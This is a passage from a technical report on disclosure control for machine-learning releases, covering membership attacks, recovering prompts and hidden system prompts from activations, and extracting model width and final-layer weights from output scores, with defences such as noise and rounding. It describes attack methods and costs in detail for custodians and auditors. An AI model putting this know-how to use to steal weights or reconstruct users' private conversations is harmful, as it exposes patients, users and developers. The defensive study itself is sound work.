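Before training, SACRO-ML checks the hyperparameters, the settings the researcher chooses, such as the smallest number of people allowed in a leaf. The custodian sets limits on these in a file that researchers can't edit. Commonly used software allows a leaf of one person by default, and SACRO-ML warns the researcher about this before she spends time and money on training. Where it can, it also switches to a training method with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's data can change the result by more than a set amount. If she changes a setting after training without retraining, perhaps to make a risky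 model look compliant, the software detects the mismatch and runs attacks on the model. When she asks for release, SACRO-ML writes a report for the checker.

After training, SACRO-ML attacks the model with LiRA and with worst-case versions of two attacks. Smith and colleagues included the worst cases because a custodian can't know what attacks people will invent after release. In the worst-case membership attack, the software trains a second model to distinguish the first model's outputs for its training records from its outputs for records kept out of training. A real attacker would rarely have such good data. Smith and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on the risk, but it covers only what an attacker can learn from the model's outputs, while anyone who receives a released model also has its weights.

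The other attack guesses a missing value. The attacker knows everything in a patient's record except, say, whether she smokes, tries both answers, and picks the one that makes the model more confident. Some successes are harmless, because a model that has learned real links between smoking and illness can help an attacker guess about anybody. SACRO-ML therefore divides the success rate on training records by the success rate on other records. If the attack works for 30% of the training records and 20% of the others, the ratio is 1.5, and only a ratio above one counts as a leak. For a quantity such as income, a guess counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true value. Smith and colleagues note that this 10% limit mirrors those statisticians commonly use to protect tables.

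### The study of tree-based models

LiRA takes a lot of computation because it trains many shadow models, so Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, looked for faster ways to find risky models first. They tested decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and XGBoost models (which add trees one at a time to correct earlier errors) on six datasets, most of them medical. This gave about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. For each combination, they split the data at random ten times and ran LiRA with 100 shadow models each time.

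Preen and Smith measured risk mainly by the attack's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen training record a higher score than a randomly chosen outside record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The riskiest settings on one dataset tended to be the riskiest on the others. They then used a dataset of 1,776 intensive-care patients to derive simple rules for spotting the riskiest fifth of settings, and tried those rules on the other five datasets.

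| Model type | Average accuracy of the rules | Share of flagged settings that were in the riskiest fifth | Share of the riskiest fifth that the rules flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 91.4% | 68–77% | 86–98% |
| Random forest | 95.2% | 80–87% | 87–95% |
| XGBoost | 94.1% | 76–92% | 78–94% |

The accuracy figures slightly overstate how well the rules work, because calling every setting low-risk would be right 80% of the time. The last two columns are more informative. They show that the rules caught most of the risky settings but also raised some false alarms.

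One of the rules flags a decision tree if its settings let it go eight or more levels deep, form leaves of seven or fewer people, and split groups of fifteen or fewer. This resembles a minimum-count rule, but Preen and Smith derived it from the results of attacks. Researchers would lose little predictive performance by obeying the rules. For random forests on one dataset, avoiding the flagged settings would lower the model's best achievable AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13.

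Preen and Smith also translated three output-checking rules into tests of a finished model. The first compares the number of training records with the number of values the model learned, like the residual degrees of freedom of a regression. The second counts how many other training records get the same output as a given record, like a threshold rule. The third checks for class disclosure, and a model fails if its predictions are too certain. For example, if the minimum is ten people and there are 1,000 training records, a model fails if it gives any outcome a probability below 1% for anyone.

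Models that failed these tests almost always showed some vulnerability to LiRA, but so did some models that passed. Preen and Smith therefore stress that a checker can use the tests to reject a model but not to certify one. The link with LiRA also depends on how they measured vulnerability. When they counted how many training records the attack found while wrongly flagging at most 1% of outside records, only 451 of the 73,600 results were statistically distinguishable from guesswork, and at 0.1% only 97 were. Significant results were far more common with another measure, which compared the records the attack was most confident were in the training data with those it was most confident were not.

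The low counts might mean that the models leaked little, or that the datasets were too small to show leakage. One dataset contains 583 people, so 0.1% of its outside records is less than one person, and the attack was allowed no mistakes.

### One exposed record

An average score such as the AUC can be close to chance even when an attack completely exposes a few people. Suppose a custodian tests a model with 10,000 training records and 10,000 outside records. The attack identifies ten patients' training records with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Its AUC is 0.5005, while guessing alone would give 0.5. Smith and colleagues object to average scores for this reason. A checker who reviews a table looks at every cell, and would not approve a cell containing one person just because the average cell holds five hundred.

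Preen and Smith ranked settings by AUC because their other measures put the settings in much the same order. This ranking may be good enough to decide which settings to avoid, but it can't show that any particular patient is safe.

European regulators may soon require evidence about the risk to each individual. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines under which data, including a trained model, count as anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every person. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, point out that attack tests get their statistical power from pooling many records and provide much less information about any one of them. They imagine a company that tests a model, finds no significant leak and releases it. One person then withdraws consent and asks for erasure. The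 pooled result reveals little about her, and once the company has deleted the training data, nobody can repeat the test.

An attack may also fail only because it was weak. In another example from Brännvall and colleagues, a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand. On 1,000 training records, it should produce about one false flag, so a few genuine leaks would not stand out. They want testers to validate attacks on cases where the answer is known, as other fields do with measuring instruments, and to report the smallest leak each attack can detect. Until testers do this, a failed attack is hard to interpret. The guidelines call for testing but don't cover how to design or validate a test.

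### RELEASE-AI and other recent guidance

Newer guidance spreads the checks over the whole project, because a custodian who first sees a model when its release is requested has few options left. RELEASE-AI, a framework from Crespi-Boixader and colleagues, has 28 statements covering six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. It assigns each statement to a role, such as researcher or environment operator, and labels it "must", "should" or "could", so that a custodian with little money knows where to start. It also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data could be.

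The 2025 poster on AI risks proposes a counterpart to the classes of statistics. It groups models by the type of output they produce, regardless of training algorithm, so staff need only agree on an unfamiliar model's group. This restores part of the old scheme, since any model in the instance-based group is known to store records. For the other groups, membership establishes only that the checker should simulate attacks. In *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*, Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson developed another framework for assessing a model's risk before release, through workshops with researchers, data owners and members of the public.

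None of this has produced a pass mark that most custodians accept. Green and colleagues wrote in 2024 that specialists broadly agree on which models are definitely safe or definitely unsafe, but that most models probably fall in between. They advise researchers to talk to a machine-learning specialist early in the project, and data services without a specialist to borrow one from another service.

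### Protecting patients while releasing the weights

All this work protects the people in the training data but allows the weights to be released. GRAIMATTER broadly assumed that the model would leave the environment. Smith and colleagues regard the inability to export models as a problem to solve, because other scientists can't reproduce results without them. A model that passes every SACRO-ML test leaves with all its weights, and no score in the software measures that loss, which is the one an AI developer most wants to prevent.

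By analogy, the tests suit one item in the auditor's file, her lie detector, if she trained it on the 200 user conversations. A checker could run a membership attack on it, and training a hundred more detectors of 4,097 numbers each would take very little compute. The result would indicate whether the detector reveals which users' conversations it was trained on. It would not show how much the detector reveals about the chatbot, and it would not help much with the activations, where the danger is that a reader could recover the text itself.

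Developers who keep their weights secret already routinely use query control, and an auditor who exports activations takes out information that the developers' customers never receive.

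## Recovering text from activations

An activation is a vector that carries information from its own token and every earlier one. In the sentence "Anna told her doctor about the seizures", the model uses its weights to compute the vector for "seizures" from all seven words. Before the auditor leaves with activations from 200 users' conversations, the custodian needs to know whether anyone could reconstruct the text from them.

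Researchers first studied text recovery with embeddings, the single vectors that search systems use to represent whole passages. Companies often store embeddings instead of text, assuming this hides the wording. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to guess a passage from its embedding and then correct the guess. The model recovered full names from clinical notes, and they concluded that embeddings need the same precautions as raw data. Li and Mihailov (2025) repeated the work in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and found that the attack was sensitive to text length but still recovered some hard-to-guess passwords. An auditor's file gives an attacker much more information, because it holds 400 vectors for a 400-token conversation, where a search system might store one.

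### The injectivity proof

Several steps inside a model do discard information. Normalisation, for example, rescales each vector to a standard size, so two vectors that differ only in size become identical. It therefore seemed likely that different texts would sometimes produce the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for models of the usual design this practically never happens. Write *r*(*s*; *θ*) for the last token's final vector when a model with weights *θ* reads the prompt *s*. With probability one, for any two prompts *s* and *s*′,

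*s* ≠ *s*′ implies *r*(*s*; *θ*) ≠ *r*(*s*′; *θ*)

Mathematicians call a function with this property injective. The proof starts from the squared distance between the two vectors:

*h*(*θ*) = ‖*r*(*s*; *θ*) − *r*(*s*′; *θ*)‖²

This distance, *h*, is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. Because every component of the model is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), *h* is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a circle drawn on a page has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. The prompts therefore collide with probability zero in a model with random initial weights. They also show that a training step can't map a region with volume into a set without volume, so the result still holds after any finite number of steps.

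The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for chatbots, if the starting weights are random and training uses gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. It doesn't cover rounded weights or components that aren't smooth, and a developer could deliberately make different inputs produce the same activations by giving two tokens the same embedding. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers are invertible only when the inputs are restricted to real language, not for arbitrary vectors.

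The theorem guarantees that two vectors differ, but not by how much. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs. They counted any pair less than 0.000001 apart as a collision and found none in any model or layer. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last.

### Recovery with the weights

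Even if every prompt has its own activations, an attacker still needs a way to find the prompt from them. Websites store passwords as hashes, codes that are practically never the same for two different passwords, yet an attacker who steals a hash usually has to guess whole passwords and check each one. Guessing whole prompts is impractical because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token prompts, far too many to try.

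SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids this by guessing one token at a time. The first token's vector depends only on that token, so SipIt runs the model on candidates until one reproduces the exported vector. It then keeps that token and repeats the search for each later token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt needs at most 320,000 guesses. In practice, SipIt uses gradients to try likely candidates first, and it needed to try only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

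SipIt recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B quantized to four bits per weight. Llama took about 550 seconds per prompt. If the time per token is no higher for longer texts, recovering one of the auditor's 400-token conversations from Llama would take six hours on a single graphics processor. Recovering all 200 would take 51 days on one processor, or about a day if an attacker had 50.

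SipIt needs the model's weights, the vectors at every position of one layer, and every token before the first unknown one. If a hidden system prompt precedes the conversation and the export leaves out its vectors, SipIt can't check its first guess unless the attacker has the system prompt from another source. This follows from how the algorithm works, but Nikolaou and colleagues didn't test leaving out those vectors as a protection. If the export includes them, SipIt should recover the system prompt too.

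In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) replace the unknown token with an adjustable vector, change it gradually until the model's output matches the exported value, then look for a real token nearby. On ten-token prompts and the last layer of GPT-2 Small, they recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with their standard settings and 97.5% with a longer search. SipIt recovered all 100 comparison prompts and took 0.65 seconds per token, while their method took 17.8 seconds per token with standard settings.

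Most of the method's errors were in common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly. These errors protect very little, because a reader can still learn a person's name and illness without words like "the" and "of". An attacker can also check the recovered text without seeing the original, by feeding it into the model and comparing the activations. The accumulated mismatch in activations was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones.

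These prompts are far shorter than a real conversation. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) attacked much longer texts in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* by adjusting all positions together. They measured the overlap between recovered and original tokens with F1, where 100 is a perfect match. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, they recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt with an F1 of 86.9. On the 25 longest prompts from a mental-health dataset, their best settings reached 97.9. None of these long Llama recoveries was perfect (one had "boyfriend" for "friend"), but they were readable. Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, was even easier to attack, with 40% to 64% of its long coding prompts recovered word for word.

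### Recovery without the weights

An attacker who lacks the weights can learn from examples instead. Dong and colleagues name as a possible attacker a safety auditor who has permission to look at activations and secretly keeps them. She runs her own texts through the model, records the activations, and trains a small translation model to turn them back into text. She then uses that model on activations from other people's texts. The results below are for middle layers.

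| Model | Test prompts | Token match (F1) | Recovered word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Short instructions like the training examples, 26 tokens on average | 96.9 | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General requests, 89 tokens on average | 65.8 | 13.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Synthetic prompts, 177 tokens on average | 72.9 | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | The 100 longest mental-health prompts | 90.8 | 2.0% |
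| Llama-3.3-70B | The 100 longest coding prompts | 60.4 | 0% |

The attack works best on texts that resemble the translator's training examples. A translator trained on general requests produced nothing meaningful on coding prompts for the 8B model. For the long prompts, Dong and colleagues trained the translator on about 9,500 examples.

The auditor wrote 300 of the conversations, so she knows their text, and the file contains their activations. These conversations look harmless because she wrote them, but the pairs of text and activations could help a reader decode the 200 conversations that users wrote. Nobody in these studies tried so few examples, so 300 may not be enough, but a reader might add examples from a related model. A translator trained on Llama-3.1 also worked on its predecessor, Llama-3, with an F1 of 78.6 on mental-health prompts.

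In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) came to the same problem through research on audit tools. Activation verbalization uses a second language model to describe an activation in plain words, with the aim of finding out what information the first model contains. They suspected that such descriptions often just repeat the input. To test this, they trained a model on web passages to reconstruct text from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. Given the vectors of all tokens, it reconstructed unfamiliar sentences with a BLEU score (a measure of shared word sequences) of 95.5 out of 100. They also found that a model given only the original text answered the standard test questions about as well as the verbalizers did.

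An auditor might offer to export such descriptions in place of the activations. A checker should presumably treat them as possible quotations from the conversation. The descriptions may also be false. When Li and colleagues trained the first model on invented attributes of invented people, the verbalizers described none of them correctly, apparently because they relied on their own knowledge.

None of these experiments recovered text for a reader who had neither the weights nor matching examples. But if the developer of a secret model later publishes the weights, or someone steals them, activations already released to an outsider would become as easy to attack as those from an open model.

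### Deeper layers and single vectors

One common protection is to release activations only from deep layers, on the theory that these hold abstract meaning and little of the wording. Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, using 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens and an attacker who had the model's weights.

| Layer | Token match (F1) | Recovered word for word |
|---|---|---|
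| 2 | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | 56.0 | 4.0% |

This attack recovered the exact text much less often from deeper layers, but it still recovered more than half the wording from the last layer. Depth protects even less against SipIt, whose running time on GPT-2 Small was only slightly longer for deeper layers.

Another option is to release one vector per conversation, usually the last token's. Many probes need only that vector, so the auditor may lose little, and reconstruction becomes much harder. Li and colleagues reached a BLEU score of only 13.3 from a single vector, and the errors were in the details that matter most for privacy. The reconstructions changed a US release date from May 2, 2003 to September 23, 2003, and the sister of Percy and Eric Snow to the sister of Michael and Joe Swan. But they stopped training before the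 model had converged, so a better-funded attacker might do better.

The injectivity proof implies that the last vector alone still identifies the whole prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector to future work, but an attacker with the weights doesn't need one if the text is easy to guess. Suppose a clinic's chatbot receives messages of the form "My name is … and I have …". With 10,000 names and 100 illnesses, there are a million possible messages, and the attacker can run them all through the model and look for the matching vector. Releasing only the last vector therefore protects a long, unpredictable conversation much better than a message that follows a known template.

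### Noise and rounding

Random noise is a common defence when a phone runs a model's first layers and sends the activations to a server that runs the rest, according to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). Dong and colleagues tested several defences at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B against an attacker who had a trained translator but not the model's weights. They measured how much the defences reduced the model's performance using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

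| Defence | Effect on text recovery | Effect on MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights to four bits | Almost none | Slight drop |
| Deleting at least 70% of the activation values at random | Recovered text still similar in meaning | Close to guessing |
| Modest noise on the input embeddings (standard deviation 0.01) | Almost none | Falls below 40% |
| Strong noise on the input embeddings (0.05 or more) | Stops the attack | Falls to guessing |
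| Differential privacy noise on the activations (*ε* = 5,000) | None | Mild drop |

Under differential privacy, one input can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e* to the power of *ε*. For *ε* = 5,000, that factor has more than 2,000 digits, so the guarantee gives no practical protection. When *ε* was lowered, the model became unusable before the attack stopped working.

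Noise stops some attacks. Dong and colleagues' method for cases where they have the model's weights failed even at the lowest level of differential privacy noise they tried. SipIt provably tolerates noise at each position up to half the distance between the two closest candidate vectors, and may fail beyond that. But testing a noise defence against an attack that ignores noise can overstate the protection. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that denoises sentence embeddings before inverting them, and its BLEU score was about two and a half times that of the 2023 method. Defences that train the model to hide its input do somewhat better than plain noise, but the one in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) reduced the attack's success by at most 35%.

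The performance losses in the table may overstate the harm to an audit. Dong and colleagues measured whether the rest of the model could still work with the damaged activations, but an auditor needs to know whether a lie detector trained on noisy activations still detects lies. They didn't measure that, and the detector might be usable even when the noise ruins the model's answers.

Rounding the exported numbers is different from rounding the model's weights. If an attacker has the same rounded model, the activations computed for each guess contain the same rounding errors, so the correct guess still matches. This may be why SipIt succeeded on the four-bit models. Li and Mihailov found that rounding the embedding itself can reduce the risk for sentence embeddings. This may not work for per-token activations, because even keeping only the sign of each number leaves 4,096 bits per token, and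 17 bits are enough to pick one token out of 128,000.

### The rule for single activations, and the case of averages

The evidence supports treating a token's activation as confidential to the same degree as the text up to and including that token. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that systems that store or transmit activations should meet the same data-protection requirements as systems that handle the prompts. The activations from the audit's 200 user conversations can therefore be released only if the conversations themselves could be. This restriction doesn't apply to the auditor's own 300 if nothing private precedes them, although their activations may still help someone recover the model's weights.

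An average over many conversations might be safer, and it would suit an auditor who wants to know how activations differ between honest and deceptive replies. None of the studies above tested whether text can be recovered from such an average, so what follows is inferred from the rules for tables.

The average would have to cover different users, because Morris and colleagues recovered text from sentence embeddings, which are typically averages over the tokens of a single passage. The auditor's own conversations shouldn't count towards the minimum. If she averages nine of hers with one user's, anyone who has her nine vectors can subtract them from the total to get the user's. In an average over all tokens, a conversation of 4,112 tokens averaged with nine of 100 tokens each supplies 82% of the vectors. Dominance rules address this problem, and the auditor can avoid it by averaging within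 each conversation first and then across users.

Differencing works on average activations just as it does on average pay. Suppose one entry of the vector averages 0.134 over 200 conversations and 0.129 over 199 of them. The entry for the missing conversation is 200 × 0.134 − 199 × 0.129 = 1.129. Rounding protects averages more than single vectors, because the subtraction multiplies every rounding error by about 200. If the custodian rounds both averages to two decimal places, both become 0.13, and the subtraction gives 0.13 instead of 1.129. However, rounding also hides small differences between groups from the auditor.

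How many users an average must cover to protect each of them remains unknown. A custodian could find out by training a translator on averages of two, five, ten and fifty conversations, and checking at what size it recovers no more about any one conversation than someone could guess without the file. The answer probably depends on the layer and on how similar the conversations are, since an average over fifty people who describe the same illness would still reveal the illness. Until someone runs this test, a minimum of ten users for activations is no better supported than any other number.

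## Recovering weights from activations and output scores

The activations from the auditor's own 300 conversations don't expose any user, but they may still reveal the model's weights, because a reader who has enough inputs and results can sometimes calculate the weights from them.

### Solving for one matrix

Much of a model's computation consists of multiplying a vector *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, which gives *y* = *Wx*. Suppose *x* has two entries and the first row of *W* holds two unknown weights, *a* and *b*. If the first entry of *y* is 5 for the input (1, 1) and 8 for the input (1, 2), then *a* + *b* = 5 and *a* + 2*b* = 8, so *b* is 3 and *a* is 2. The input (2, 2) would not work as the second example, because it is the first input doubled and adds no information about the weights.

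The same method works at full size. If *x* has *d* entries, each row of *W* has *d* unknown weights, and each pair of *x* and *y* gives one equation per row. A reader therefore needs *d* pairs whose inputs are independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix *X* and the results as the columns of *Y*, the solution is

*W* = *Y* *X*⁻¹

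For *d* = 4,096, a reader needs 4,096 pairs to recover a square *W*. The *y* vectors in those pairs contain 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, as many as *W* has entries. At 400 tokens per conversation, eleven conversations could supply enough vectors, and the outputs would take up only about 34 megabytes.

With 4,095 pairs, infinitely many matrices still fit the data. Talaria, the system described in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses this fact to protect weights. It lets a customer hide her text from the cloud company that runs the model. The company multiplies disguised vectors by *W*, and a protected machine on the customer's side removes the disguise. To do this, the machine needs the products of *W* with some known vectors, and Talaria supplies fewer than *d* of these products.

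However, the machine also has the true input and output of *W* for every token it processes, and the main argument for secrecy doesn't include those pairs. A few thousand tokens could be enough to determine *W*, so Talaria's weights are safe only while its restrictions on the machine's software stop the customer from calculating *W*. Any limit on vectors has to cover everything the recipient holds.

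### Why a whole layer is harder

The auditor's file doesn't contain such pairs. It has the vectors that came out of layer 20 but not the ones that went in, and a reader who knows only *y* can't separate *W* from *x*. For any invertible matrix *G*,

*Wx* = (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*x*)

so the weights *WG* with the inputs *G*⁻¹*x* fit the export equally well. The reader can then recover *W* only up to a change of coordinates.

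This protection disappears if the reader can compute *x* independently. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work that extracted a private final layer from a model whose other layers were public. A developer who retrains only the last few layers of a public model is in a similar position. At the start of a model, the reader usually doesn't need to solve for anything, because a token's vector before the first layer is a copy of a row in the lookup table, which is part of the weights.

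Nonlinear steps also make the weights harder to recover, though a simple one adds little protection. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the reader gets an ordinary equation for a row of weights only when that row's result is positive. If that happens half the time, the reader needs about twice as many input-output pairs.

A complete layer is much harder to recover because it combines several matrices, whose intermediate results the export leaves out, and because each token's vector depends on earlier tokens. In a model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, a layer has roughly 200 million weights. Each exported vector gives 4,096 equations, so a reader needs at least 50,000 vectors, with their inputs, to have as many equations as unknowns. If the auditor exported layers 19 and 20 for all 500 conversations, she would supply 200,000. But the equations are nonlinear,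 so a reader might be unable to solve them even with that many.

If the file contains only layer 20's activations, a reader who knows the text has to solve for all 20 layers below it, which have about 4 billion weights. The file has only 819 million values, too few to determine all the weights unless the reader already knows a lot about the model, for example because the developer started from a public one.

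Experiments on small networks suggest that the nonlinear problem is difficult. In the working draft *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the weights of small networks with help that a real attacker wouldn't have, including gradients, hidden activations and some of the true weights. On the largest artificial network they tested, they recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer when the network used ReLU. They recovered between 51 and 57 when it used Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, but this advantage didn't hold for every network and layer. They adapted a method meant for attackers who see only the model's final answer, so a method built for complete activations might do better.

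Normalisation does little to protect a layer's weights when an audit releases both the layer's inputs and its outputs, because the reader can repeat the rescaling. Rounding adds a small error to each equation for the weights, but a reader with more input-output pairs than the solution requires can average much of that error away.

Even a successful attack leaves some ambiguity about the weights. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving those out of it doesn't change the network's outputs, and neither does reordering the neurons within a layer. This doesn't protect the developer, since all of these sets of weights work equally well.

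### What output scores reveal

The final layer is the easiest to attack, because it is usually a single matrix and no nonlinear step hides the scores it produces. In a model of width 2 with a three-token vocabulary, if the final matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third score is always the sum of the first two. Each output is a list of three numbers, but all possible outputs lie on a plane, and anyone who collects a few can discover this without seeing the matrix.

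In the same way, a model of width 4,096 with 100,000 tokens produces lists of 100,000 scores that all lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions. Carlini and colleagues, and independently Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used this to attack commercial models. Put *n* score vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix *Q*. Then

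*Q* = *WH*

where *W* is the final layer and the columns of *H* are the hidden vectors. However large *n* is, *Q* can't have more independent columns than the model is wide. Once a reader has 4,096 independent outputs, every further output is a combination of those, and the point at which this happens reveals the width.

Because of rounding, real outputs are never exact combinations. The attackers therefore compute singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction, and look for a sharp drop. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models and found the width to within one dimension for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

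The same calculation recovers the final layer's weights, *W*, multiplied by an unknown matrix, *G*. To measure the error, Carlini and colleagues chose the *G* that brought the recovered weights closest to the true ones. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the typical error per weight was 0.00005, compared with about 0.02 for random weights.

Commercial services didn't provide full score vectors, but some returned the log-probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. Customers could reconstruct the full vectors by combining these two functions. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models.

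| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, a power of two, and that faulty outputs had inflated the count. They then guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time, because most known models of that width are about that size. This second guess is much less well supported than the measurement, but it shows how a reader can infer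 more from a single disclosed fact.

It is unclear how much harm comes from revealing a model's width or one of its layers. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning one layer, and Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model. OpenAI nevertheless asked Carlini's team not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5 models.

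Finlayson and colleagues also thought outsiders could use the leak to hold companies to account, because the subspace works as a signature of the model. If the scores change but the subspace doesn't, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. A new subspace means the final layer has changed. A custodian that removes all score vectors from an audit export therefore also removes evidence that could show whether the company later sold the model the auditor tested.

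### Defences and later attacks

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by autumn 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered log-probabilities, and only for a few models. An auditor with grey-box access may therefore see values that customers no longer can, and her exports could make the attack possible again.

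The 2025 paper also examines how much more an attacker could recover. Most models normalise the last hidden vector, which places it on a sphere, and the final matrix stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. An attacker who finds the exact ellipsoid can recover the final layer up to a rotation, rather than only up to an arbitrary linear transformation. But determining an ellipsoid in *d* dimensions takes about *d*(*d* + 3)/2 outputs. For *d* = 4,096 this is about 8.4 million, and the auditor's 500 conversations would supply only 200,000.

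Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting the outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo prices. An auditor with direct access would avoid these costs but would still have to do the calculation, whose running time grows with the sixth power of the model's width. Finlayson and colleagues completed it for a model of width 64. For a typical 70-billion-parameter model, they extrapolated a running time of thousands of years on 64 processors, but they advise readers not to take this figure too seriously.

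A thief can learn more from a layer recovered up to a rotation than from one recovered only up to a general linear transformation *G*. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary! (2026)* describes a way to study what a model has learned from its final matrix and its list of tokens, by finding the tokens that score highest along each of the matrix's main directions. A rotation doesn't change which tokens score highest, but a general *G* does, so the cheap attack of 2024 doesn't give a thief enough to use this method directly.

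Noise protects the weights better than it protects the width. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added random noise to the scores of a toy model of width 64. The attack found the correct width even when the noise was as large as the scores, but the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. Carlini and colleagues suggested hiding the width by adding fake dimensions, and they made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

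A checker can't assume that rounding an export makes it safe, because rounding can itself create a leak. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so in exact arithmetic nobody can work out that constant from the model's choice of tokens. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that rounding inside the computer can reveal the constant to someone who can adjust the scores and sees only which token the model picks. They combined this with earlier methods to recover the complete final layer of a small model, 512 tokens by 64 dimensions, up to a change of coordinates. They also found that subtracting the largest score from all the others before applying any adjustment fixes the leak.

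None of these attacks recovers weights below the final layer, and Khilar argues that outputs alone can't reveal most of those weights. In one toy model, the inputs used only 8 of 64 dimensions, and Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a hidden matrix without affecting any output. But the model never used those weights, so someone stealing it wouldn't need them. The result also assumes that the reader sees only outputs, whereas an auditor may export vectors from the hidden layers.

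### Copies that work without the true weights

A competitor may not care about the exact weights if a copy behaves the same way. Biswas and colleagues found that copies of their two smallest artificial networks agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs, but they stress that such agreement doesn't show that the weights are right. For two networks that classify photographs, agreement was only 56% and 58%.

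Developers usually make a substitute for a language model by distillation, training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". Output scores make this easier. If the teacher answers "Paris", its scores might also show that "Lyon" was a distant second. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation (2026)* describes a method that trains the student to minimise the difference between its probabilities and the teacher's, and calls full scores a richer signal than text alone.

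Students can also learn from a teacher's activations. *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens (2025)* presents a method that trains a smaller student to match them. *Train What You Deploy (2026)* tests a related method on Llama-3.2-3B, which has a width of 3,072. The method sets the student's starting weights by fitting them to the teacher's activations on a few hundred passages of 2,048 tokens, then trains the student on 10 billion tokens. A student half as wide as the teacher scored 54.67 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with the teacher's 60.56. Students reached the teacher's score only when they were nearly as wide.

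The auditor's file contains 200,000 tokens. That is within a few times the number used to set the starting weights, but the main training used 50,000 times as many tokens as her file. Both methods also use the teacher's own weights, which she doesn't have. Her file alone is therefore unlikely to produce a good general copy. It might help somebody imitate a narrow skill, such as how the chatbot handles one kind of request, but none of these studies tried to build a copy from a fixed file of activations without the teacher's weights.

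### A ceiling on the number of vectors

The algebra suggests that checkers could count the independent vectors in an export, layer by layer, and compare the total with the number needed to determine something secret. The closest published equivalent to this rule is Talaria's limit on set-up vectors. The numbers below are for a model of width 4,096.

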